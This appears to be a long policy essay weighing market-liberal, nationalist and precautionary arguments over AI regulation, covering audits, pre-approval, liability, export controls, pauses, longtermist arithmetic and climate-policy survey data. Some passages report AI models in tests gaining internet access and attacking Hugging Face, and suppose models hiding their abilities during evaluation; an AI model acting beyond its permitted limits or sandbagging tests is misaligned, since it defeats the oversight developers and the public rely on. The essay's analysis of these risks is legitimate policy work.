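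Opponents of regulation disagree about audits. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, supports private institutions that would stand between the state and the leading developers. Stout objects to a similar scheme, in which the state licenses private verifiers. The verifiers would need access to company secrets and the power to withdraw certificates, so the scheme would still depend on the state. Developers would also pay the verifiers, as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. The engineer who trusted a private auditor to remove a quarter of the risk would have to lower that figure if the auditor feared losing its client.

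The verdicts below are those of the writers discussed here, and other market liberals may differ.

| Measure | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Can pass | Thierer is open to national rules; the Cato Institute worries about effects on speech |
| Independent audit | Disputed | Ball supports private oversight bodies; Stout opposes licensed verifiers |
| Approval before release | Fails | It is slow and invites capture and favouritism |
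| Liability | Passes with limits | Thierer wants tailored rules; Ball distrusts juries that second-guess software design |
| Export and security controls | Improvised controls fail | Londoño wants published reasons and a right of appeal |
| A pause | Fails | Thierer expects many countries to refuse; Londoño expects attackers to catch up with defenders |
| International agreement | Narrow treaties can pass | Thierer rejects a global regulator |

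Requiring approval before an AI model's release meets the firmest opposition. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce a new model within months. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their models, and that a barrier to release would lengthen the time when only the companies have access. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

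Thierer gives treaties qualified support in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He credits international efforts with part of the fall but says nobody can separate their effect from that of the weapons' great cost. Software is much cheaper to copy, so he expects less from similar controls on AI.

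### When nobody is left to correct the mistake

Bostrom argued that societies cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, because someone has to survive a mistake to correct it. Liability and insurance, the remedies market liberals favour, have the same weakness. A court cannot compensate the victims of extinction, and an insurer could sell cover against it very cheaply because nobody would be left to make a claim.

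Libertarian principles don't settle how much risk one person may impose on another. Most libertarians reject any right to kill strangers, but most also accept that airliners may fly over people's houses without their consent, despite the small risk of a crash. A libertarian who thought the danger from AI was large enough could therefore support restraints on it as a defence of individual rights.

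Thierer answers Bostrom by quoting his admission that halting technological development would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Thierer considers this unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right. His reply is a sound objection to a general ban on invention, but Bostrom proposed only limited restrictions on dangerous technologies. Nearly all inventors would be unaffected by a testing rule for a handful of AI developers.

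Thierer's exception for catastrophes may also be too narrow. Extinction caused by AI would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but many people who worry about it consider it neither highly probable nor immediate. Governments restrict uranium even though most people who might want some would never build a bomb, because even a small chance of a nuclear explosion is bad enough. The cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends would weigh the probability of a harm together with its size, so even a small chance of extinction could justify a costly precaution.

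James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, warns against "Pascal's mugging", reasoning in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every ordinary concern. His warning would be a good reason to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but many AI researchers put the chance at 10%, which is not tiny.

After the incidents of July 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, opposed the pause but granted that loss of control "should be taken seriously". He blamed incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had mistakenly given models internet access. He found the OpenAI incident more serious because the model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended, and he wanted evaluators to learn from it to build better test environments.

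This approach keeps trial and error but applies it to near misses. It can work if small accidents come before large ones and resemble them. A model that hid its abilities during tests might give no warning, and an engineered epidemic that succeeded at the first attempt would give none.

Ball makes a larger concession. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but supports rules against catastrophic misuse, such as a devastating cyberattack. He wants to prevent mass death and considers national defence one of the main reasons for having a state. He also thinks companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that far exceed what they could pay for, such as an attack that causes $5 trillion in damage and was made possible by a company worth $800 billion. His most distinctive reason is fear of the state. He expects the security services to seize control of advanced AI and keep it from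 the public unless someone defines the state's role in advance. He says many libertarians who share this fear deny or play down the risks, which he thinks would delay such a takeover only briefly.

An article by Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called for "appropriate guardrails", according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*. In Hyperdimensional, Ball denies that he is secretly pursuing regulatory capture or is an effective altruist. He remains sceptical of existential risk, opposes pauses, and limits his exception to harm that people cause with AI. Yet his argument about incentives would apply equally to a disaster that an AI caused on its own, because the company would be no better able to pay for it. He leaves that case out because he doubts it will happen, so evidence that it was likely could widen his exception without changing his politics.

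## The nationalist case for putting one's own country first

Dean Ball fears that his own country's security services will take over advanced AI, whereas a nationalist is more likely to fear that another country's security services will do so. Nationalism here means the view that a government should put its own citizens and independence first. American nationalists have used this view to argue for both speed and restraint in developing AI, and it does not by itself favour either.

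Nationalists argue that a government owes its citizens more protection than it owes foreigners, because citizens pay its taxes, obey its laws and may have to fight for it. They need not think that foreigners' lives are worth less, just as parents who feed their own children first need not think that other children matter less. But this duty affects what a nationalist counts against a safety measure. Suppose the engineer's private audit delayed an American model by three months while a Chinese competitor faced no audit. The engineer would count the lost time and money, and a nationalist would also count any advantage China gained.

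Nationalists value sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself without outside authority, because it protects citizens' self-rule. Voters can remove legislators who pass a bad AI law, but not the staff of an international agency. Nationalists may therefore reject an agency's rule that they would have voted for at home.

Nationalists also see a rival's lead in a decisive technology as a possible catastrophe in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but not under the U.S. Code, because people would survive. Someone who expects a rival to take over if it wins may accept more risk of an accident in order to get there first. Suppose, with invented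 figures, that hurrying raises the chance of losing control of AI from 2% to 4% but lowers the chance of foreign domination from 10% to 5%. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if foreign domination would be more than 40% as bad as losing control. Two people could accept all four percentages and still disagree, because one thinks life under a foreign dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction and the other thinks it would be much less bad.

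### Relative gains

An agreement can benefit both sides and still fail because it benefits one of them more. Realists, who study international relations on the assumption that states must provide for their own security, call this the problem of relative gains. A state that gains less may later find that its partner has turned the difference into weapons. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the idea as

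*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what a state gains from an agreement, *W* is what its partner gains, *k* is how much the state minds falling behind, and *U* is the value it places on the agreement overall.

Suppose the United States and China consider sharing methods for making AI more reliable, and that the United States would gain 10 units and China 15. If *k*, the weight the United States gives to the gap between the two gains, is 0, it values the agreement at 10. If *k* is 1, it values the agreement at 5. If *k* is 3, the value is −5 and the United States refuses, even though the agreement would have made it better off. China could make the agreement acceptable by giving the United States something worth 2.5 units, which would leave both with 12.5. Between allies, *k* is usually low. Few Americans would reject an agreement because Canada gained more from it.

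A nationalist has the least reason to refuse an agreement to prevent a disaster that would destroy both countries. If both avoid the same loss, the difference in their gains, *W* − *V*, is zero and *k* no longer matters. Limits on AI are harder to agree on because they also affect who is ahead. A freeze would stop the follower from catching up and the leader from winning decisively, so each side may think the other gains more. Anyone who doubts the danger will see only this difference in gains.

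### Winning the race

Competitive nationalists want their country to lead. The clearest official statement of their reasoning is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which David Sacks signed with the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. They argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, so the United States must win, as it won the space race. In a preface, Donald Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

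The comparison with the space race is incomplete because that race ended with the Moon landing, while the plan's introduction names no point at which the United States will have won the AI race. If the country must keep its lead indefinitely, there will never be a good time to slow down.

Competitive nationalists often reach the same conclusions about regulation as market liberals, for different reasons. The White House wants to remove rules that slow American companies, and it wants federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. Market liberals would object to these rules even if the United States had no rivals. But they would find it hard to support the rest of the programme, in which the government helps companies sell American AI abroad and pressures allies to restrict their own exports.

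The plan's chapter on diplomacy and security, which AGORA reproduces in full, proposes exploring location checks on advanced chips to make sure they have not reached countries of concern. It also proposes extending export controls from chip-making machines to the component systems inside them. If allies sell such goods in place of the United States, the plan recommends that the United States use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

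The plan also has safety measures, most of them against foreign enemies and other attackers. Government experts would test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House reasons that adversaries will probably soon have models with similar capabilities. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of relying on promises. The case for research into how models work and how to control them is also partly military, since commanders cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems. This complicates any exchange of safety methods, because a method that makes AI more reliable could also strengthen a rival's army.

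In the plan, the White House encourages American developers to release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". But Chinese developers can download them too, without buying American chips.

### Protecting workers and families

Protective nationalists want to shield their country's workers, families and borders, and they see technology companies as one of the threats. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). He argues that the country rests on the worth and liberty of ordinary people, that transhumanists despise ordinary human limits, and that AI would give a small elite power over everyone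 else.

Hawley proposed to reserve most jobs for humans. Only humans would drive cars and trucks, make contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and people could sue companies that used their data. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so if self-driving vehicles prove safer than human drivers, banning them would save jobs but allow deaths that the vehicles could have prevented.

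Hawley also wants the government to inspect frontier AI. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate. It covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would study incidents including loss of control, deception by AI and serious damage to labour markets. Officials would also have to prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

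These duties are much stricter than those in the audit law that a Democratic governor signed in Illinois. Under the Senate bill, a 30-day violation would cost at least $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A protective nationalist can thus ask for tougher rules than many American liberals have enacted. However, the bill has a large gap. Developers must take part in the tests, but they could still release a model that did badly.

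Hawley does not need a high estimate of existential risk to support any of this. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted companies to pay for the harm their products cause. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, quotes him comparing AI with any other faulty product. The legislation he outlined, however, would make companies liable for an AI agent's actions only if they had designed the agent recklessly, which victims in many ordinary product cases do not have to prove.

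Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, wants to regulate AI at home and break completely with China. He told NPR in *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) that he wanted a regulator, perhaps like the old Atomic Energy Commission, but no halt to American development. He would cut China off from American technology and expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies. He believes that China depends on American technology and that cutting it off would therefore give the United States time to regulate. The White House, by contrast, wants to use an American lead to get further ahead.

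Bannon also suspects that the largest companies want rules that keep out competitors. Thierer shares this suspicion and concludes that there should be fewer rules, whereas Bannon concludes that the companies should not write the rules.

Other nationalists object that isolation would weaken the country. Senator Hawley's office announced a bill to ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it (*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). Gupta and Reddie warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that the bill could damage the technical dominance it was meant to defend. Bannon's proposed expulsions would do similar damage. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR.

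The dispute divides the American right. Perrotta (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Daily Signal White House reporter told Steve Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention and that three had united against Andreessen's accelerationists. According to American Compass (2026), a populist think tank, Hawley has told Republicans to choose between "the party of the boardroom" and a party of workers and families.

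### Keeping international bodies out

Sovereignty-first nationalists want national authorities to make the rules, whatever those rules are. Kratsios took this position at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The White House is less absolute in the Action Plan. It complains that the UN, the G7 and similar bodies have promoted burdensome rules and "cultural agendas", and that Chinese companies have influenced their standards, but it tells American diplomats to stay and argue for a different approach. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes the administration's attitude to such bodies as often inconsistent and arguably hostile.

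The Chinese government speaks of sovereignty while supporting an international body to govern AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backed discussions of such a body within the UN (Wasil and Durgin, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Premier Li Qiang followed it with a 13-point plan in July 2025 (ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The plan calls for "respect for national sovereignty" and a framework based in the UN, while the American plan calls for an alliance built on American technology (PYMNTS, *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*). Concern about relative gains may explain part of the difference, since China has a vote and many partners in the UN but would have no say in an alliance led by Washington.

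China's domestic rules help explain its attachment to sovereignty. Wasil and Durgin quote a national standard that tells companies to be cautious about models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also lists content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks. A government that defines safety this way could welcome foreign help with self-copying models and still refuse any outside review of its censorship.

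Smaller countries worry about depending on foreign suppliers, including American ones. In December 2024, Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy with C$2 billion for domestic computing capacity. The strategy allotted up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to attract private investment in data centres, and up to C$300 million to help companies buy computing time. A month earlier, Canada had opened an AI safety institute that works with foreign counterparts. A government can therefore want its own computing capacity without wanting to exclude international bodies.

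### The seven measures

The table uses the American statements for competitive and protective nationalism. Asterisks mark inferences.

| Measure | Competitive | Protective | Sovereignty-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Prefers cooperation with security agencies to broad duties* | Accepts, and adds reports on replaced workers | Accepts national rules* |
| Independent audit | Accepts government tests in partnership with developers | Accepts compulsory government tests | Accepts auditors under national control* |
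| Approval before release | Refuses as a burden on innovation* | Accepts a ban on release for developers that avoid testing | Leaves it to each state* |
| Liability | Wary; the White House ordered a review of liability theories that burden AI | Accepts for reckless design and use | Accepts in national courts* |
| Export and security controls | Welcomes, but disagrees about sales to rivals | Welcomes a near-total break with China | Welcomes its own and resents foreign ones* |
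| A pause | Refuses, for fear of helping China | Bannon wants time to regulate but no halt | Refuses one imposed from abroad* |
| International agreement | Prefers export controls agreed with allies | Unclear; Bannon would cut China off | Refuses outside authority over the state |

Nationalists' stated positions mostly favor export controls and oppose treaties, as one would expect, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents argue that the chips help China catch up. Both sides want the United States to win, and evidence on how quickly China could replace the chips might settle much of their disagreement.

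Nationalists' resistance to treaties is also narrower than one might expect. The White House wants allies to adopt common export controls, which would limit those allies' freedom to trade. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which calls for cooperation on AI risks, and agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, though neither step gave an outside body power over them.

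### Vaccine nationalism

Governments faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rich countries ordered most of the early vaccine supply in advance and served their own populations first. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given 25 doses in total. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022, partly because India, an important supplier, held back exports in the spring of 2021 as its own epidemic worsened. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

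Nationalists can defend the advance orders for vaccines. Governments took a financial risk on vaccines that might have failed, and companies built factories partly because of those orders. If rich countries had not expected to get doses first, they might have paid less, and everyone might have waited longer.

The duty to citizens does not settle how much priority they should have. Suppose, with invented figures, that vaccinating 20,000 healthy young adults at home prevents one death, while vaccinating 400 elderly people abroad also prevents one. A government that sends its next doses to the young adults must value a citizen's life more than 50 times as highly as a foreigner's, unless it has other reasons, such as slowing the spread at home. Its citizens may also benefit from sharing doses, since new variants can appear wherever a virus spreads. Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron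 variant in November 2021, although nobody has shown that more vaccination there would have prevented it.

A dose of vaccine can be used only once, but developers can copy a method for making AI safer at almost no cost. That should make the method easier to share, but concern about relative gains makes it harder, because a rival could use the method to build better weapons. The governments that kept vaccines mostly wanted the doses for their own people, while a government that keeps such a method secret may simply want to deny it to a rival.

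## The case for precaution and its own commitments

Supporters of restraint also hold settled views before they consider a particular danger. An environmentalist may believe that anyone proposing something risky should first show that it is safe. Longtermists give moral weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. Critics of technology companies distrust whatever adds to their power, and many religious believers think that some decisions must stay with human beings. Any of them may want to slow AI development, but for different reasons, and they disagree about which protections they would accept.

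### Precaution and the risks of caution

Precaution is the rule that a serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proven the harm. Much of its appeal comes from past failures to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers such as lung disease from asbestos because nobody had proven them, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

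The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. They called for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, and they placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Thierer's description of the principle fits Wingspread much better than Rio, which does not require anyone to prove that a technology is safe.

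In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the stronger version. A regulator who followed it could not choose any option, because every option carries some risk. She could not allow a nuclear power station, because it might have an accident, and she could not refuse it, because people may then burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give clear advice only because people ignore some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and pay more attention to how bad an outcome is than to how likely it is.

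These biases may explain why people like the principle, but they don't show that any particular precaution is a mistake. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as a small chance of fire justifies buying insurance. He objects to the strong version of the principle, which covers more than serious or irreversible damage, as he explained in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*.

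A usable rule therefore needs a threshold. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because 6 is more than 5. But if the better circumstances had a probability of 99%, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90. Gardiner would use maximin only if four conditions hold:

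- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

People who disagree about pausing AI development often disagree about these conditions. Andreessen would deny that extinction by AI is realistic. Another accelerationist might accept the danger but care a great deal about the cures that a pause would delay. A nationalist might reply that the worst case under a pause, foreign domination, is also unacceptable, so a pause guarantees no tolerable minimum.

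Even people who want to be cautious may disagree about what caution requires. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst result, therefore favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret, which some economists prefer, selects the option that could fall short of the alternative by the smallest maximum amount. A useless treatment would leave things 5 worse than doing nothing, while withholding a treatment that would have worked would leave them 7 worse than using it, so this rule favours treatment. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the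 Earth by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, presents a similar choice, and both its supporters and its opponents can claim to be cautious.

### Why irreversible harm may deserve extra weight

Sunstein later defended a narrower kind of precaution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it. The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model's weights, because a developer that withholds them can still release them next year, but nobody can recall them once people have made copies.

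Suppose that releasing a model's weights would bring $1 billion in benefits if the model is harmless and a net loss of $3 billion if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. The expected value of releasing them now is $200 million. If a year of testing would cost $100 million and reveal whether the model is dangerous, the expected value of waiting is $700 million, because the developer would release only a harmless model. Waiting is therefore better, even though immediate release has a positive expected value. But if the tests could not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, the developer would spend the $100 million without improving its decision.

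Opponents of restraint can also appeal to irreversibility, because a patient who dies waiting for a delayed medicine cannot be brought back. Sunstein conceded in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in one direction. Supporters of restraint therefore need to add that extinction would kill far more people and end every chance to correct other mistakes.

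They can also point to biases against precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability. He added that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far in the future.

### Longtermism and very small probabilities

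Longtermists reach the case for restraint by multiplication. The expected number of lives that a measure saves is

Δ*p* × *N*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of extinction and *N* is the number of people whose lives depend on avoiding it. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. With that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation. If only the 8 billion or so people alive today count, it would save 8,000.

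If the measure cost $1 billion, that would be 10 cents per life on the longtermist count and $125,000 per life on the other. American regulators often accept spending several million dollars to prevent one death, so the measure would be well worth the money even to someone who gave future people no weight. Longtermism makes the most difference when a measure is extremely expensive or removes only a tiny share of the risk. Delay also matters somewhat to longtermists, because a slower start could mean fewer future lives, a loss that Bostrom has tried to calculate.

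The estimate of *N* depends heavily on the level of risk in future centuries. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six. If the chance of extinction were that high in every century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries. With 10 billion births per century, *N* would be 60 billion, and the same measure would save 60,000 lives instead of 10 billion. Longtermists who use very large values of *N* must therefore expect the danger to fall sharply at some point.

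They must also count it as a loss if possible people never exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects this. She thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, which is still a strong reason to prevent it.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp criticise an outlook in research on existential risk that they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermists believe that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

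Cremer and Kemp, who want more restraint on AI, criticize Ord's *The Precipice* for calling AI the largest existential risk but recommending research on making advanced AI safe, not moratoria, transparency measures or surveys of citizens. They think this choice reflects either a belief that nobody can stop the technology or a wish to have it. They also object to Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes may require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. In their view, a small group with unusual values should not decide which of these risks everyone else must take.

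Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the field's values are unusual is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and that their median age was in the early thirties, but many risk researchers never joined that association. Their evidence about the field itself is that its main centres are in a few elite universities and that very rich donors supply much of its money.

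Evidence on the field's party politics is weaker still. A few effective altruists discussing their movement online have described it as overwhelmingly left wing, although one pointed out that views on the American left can count as centrist in Europe. These are impressions, and even an accurate count of Democratic voters among effective altruists would not show how many of them support a pause, or how many researchers outside the movement share their politics.

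Defenders of the field could reply that most moral views condemn extinction, as Cremer and Kemp agree, so the case for preventing it does not depend on transhumanism. They could also point out that Cremer and Kemp describe an "ideal type" and accept that individual writers depart from it.

Ord tries to avoid choosing humanity's values. He proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient public discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp answer that people have to know which futures are bad before they can say which risks to reduce. This is a good objection when the danger is a permanent dictatorship or a halt in technical progress, but a much weaker one when the danger is extinction.

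Others reply that the field takes moral uncertainty seriously. One method is to weight each moral theory by how likely it seems to be true. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism then tends to dominate because the values it assigns are so large. Suppose a woman who thinks the theory has a 1% chance of being right must choose between saving a million living people and lowering the risk of extinction by enough to save 10 billion future people in expectation. One per cent of 10 billion is 100 million, which is still far more than a million, so a theory she almost entirely rejects determines her choice. Defenders could cap the influence of any one theory, but they would have to justify the cap.

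Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how extinction might happen from the question of how bad it would be, and let the public deliberate about which risks to accept. Future people cannot take part in that deliberation, as a longtermist could object, but longtermists cannot ask them what they want either. Under both approaches, someone living now has to speak for them.

### Corporate power and present harms

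Some critics of technology companies distrust the emphasis on extinction. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, written after Andreessen published his manifesto, attacks both effective altruism and e/acc. Both assume that superhuman AI is close, but effective altruism expects disaster and e/acc expects abundance. The essay argues that both predictions distract people from the largely unseen human labour behind AI, biased algorithms and the loss of artists' rights, and that this suits the people who profit from AI.

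An egalitarian has reasons to slow AI development that don't depend on the risk of extinction. If AI makes a few companies richer and leaves workers with less bargaining power, slowing it may be worthwhile even if humans never lose control of it.

The charge of distraction is harder to support. A belief can be convenient for a company and still be true, and attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. An independent inspector with access to a company's models could look for both bias and signs of deception. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also weakened the division between present and future harms, since an AI system acting outside its limits had harmed a company. The charge is stronger when applied to budgets and legislative time, which officials have to divide between competing concerns.

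### Pope Leo XIV and human responsibility

Pope Leo XIV combines this concern about inequality with a religious argument about responsibility. He warned in August 2026 that AI could become a form of "economic colonialism", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*. In his first encyclical, a letter of formal Church teaching launched three months earlier, he called for strong regulation and a slowdown. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch, and in his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) the pope accepted Olah's invitation to "walk together" despite their differences.

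Leo's central claim is that people must remain responsible for what machines do. According to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, his encyclical says it is "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. If the wrong lies in handing over the decision, it would be wrong to let a weapon decide even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so comparing expected deaths alone would not address his objection.

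Leo also prefers a reliable system to a more powerful one whose consequences people cannot foresee or control. NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026) quotes the statement in full. This preference is close to maximin, since it gives up possible gains for a better worst case. He accepts AI in principle but thinks people should reject some of its uses. Like Hawley, he fears that a privileged few will benefit at everyone else's expense, but he wants effective international institutions, which many nationalists oppose.

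Leo does not claim to know that AI will cause a catastrophe. When Donald Trump called fears of AI escaping control a "hoax", the pope replied that experts' concerns were not "fake news", but added that he was not panicking and slept at night, according to AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. Secular campaigners have welcomed his support. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, cited his call to "disarm" AI in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*.

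Members of the alliance could support a pause now and disagree completely about what should follow it. Leo holds that machines are "tools, not persons", while some transhumanists hope that digital minds will one day live better lives than humans do.

### Protections that supporters of restraint resist

People who take a danger seriously may still reject a remedy for it. The table lists common objections within each group, though not all members share them.

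| Group | What some or all of them resist | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | Nuclear power and geoengineering | Both could cause new and lasting damage |
| AI safety advocates | Open release of model weights | Nobody can withdraw them if they prove dangerous |
| AI safety advocates | Reliance on liability and insurance | Neither can repair an extinction |
| Critics of technology companies | Policies centred on extinction | They may neglect present harms and enhance the companies' prestige |
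| Leo XIV and those who agree with him | Legal personhood for AI systems | Victims would face a machine instead of the people responsible |

Some of these objections conflict. AI safety advocates who oppose open weights would leave the most capable models with a few companies, which is what many critics of those companies want to prevent. The critics may prefer open release so that universities and small firms can examine the models and build on them. Better evidence on how much open models help attackers might narrow the disagreement, but the two groups would still have to decide how much danger to accept to keep a few companies from holding so much power.

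## Do people reject the danger or the remedy? Evidence from climate change and pandemics

Some people who dislike a remedy go on to doubt the danger itself, though environmentalists who oppose nuclear power usually still believe in climate change. In the formula *p* × *L* × *r* > *C*, disliking a remedy should raise the cost *C* but not change the probability *p*, because disliking carbon taxes is no evidence about how fast the planet is warming. If *p* falls too, the cause may be motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. Researchers have looked for it mostly in opinions about climate change and COVID-19.

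### Free-market belief and support for protection

Bretter and Schulz (2025) found that people who believe strongly in free markets support climate policies less in all six countries they studied, as they explained in Down To Earth's *People with neoliberal views are less likely to support climate-friendly policies*. For *Public support for climate policies and its ideological predictors across countries*, they surveyed 11,964 people in Brazil, China, Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about regulation, taxes, subsidies and information rules, such as a duty to disclose emissions. Individualism, defined as the belief that people are responsible for their own fortunes, also went with lower support, while trust in public institutions went with higher support. Both of these links were stronger in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States than in the other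 three countries.

Support also depended on the type of measure. In Germany, support for regulation and taxes was as low as 18%, while 35% supported subsidies and 36% supported information rules. In Brazil, China and South Africa, between 74% and 79% supported information rules.

The same two researchers had measured the link with free-market belief more exactly in Britain. In *Climate policy support in the UK*, Bretter and Schulz (2024) asked 1,911 people about proposals made by British parties and the government. They then calculated how the odds of agreeing changed with each extra point on a scale of free-market belief, holding party, income, environmental values and several other factors constant. If 80% of people agree with a policy, the odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.25 reduces them to 1 to 1, or 50% agreement. The last column of the table applies this calculation to each type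 of measure, starting from a hypothetical 80%.

| Type of measure | Example | Odds ratio | Agreement after one more point of free-market belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | A ban on selling petrol cars | 0.42 | 63% |
| Market-based | Carbon trading, taxes or subsidies | 0.25 | 50% |
| Information | Environmental labels | 0.30 | 55% |
| Voluntary | Standards that an industry sets for itself | 0.56 | 69% |

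Dislike of coercion cannot explain all of this, because free-market belief was more strongly linked with opposition to labels than with opposition to bans, which restrict people more. The low figure for market-based measures is understandable, since someone who wants the state to leave markets alone may regard a carbon tax as interference.

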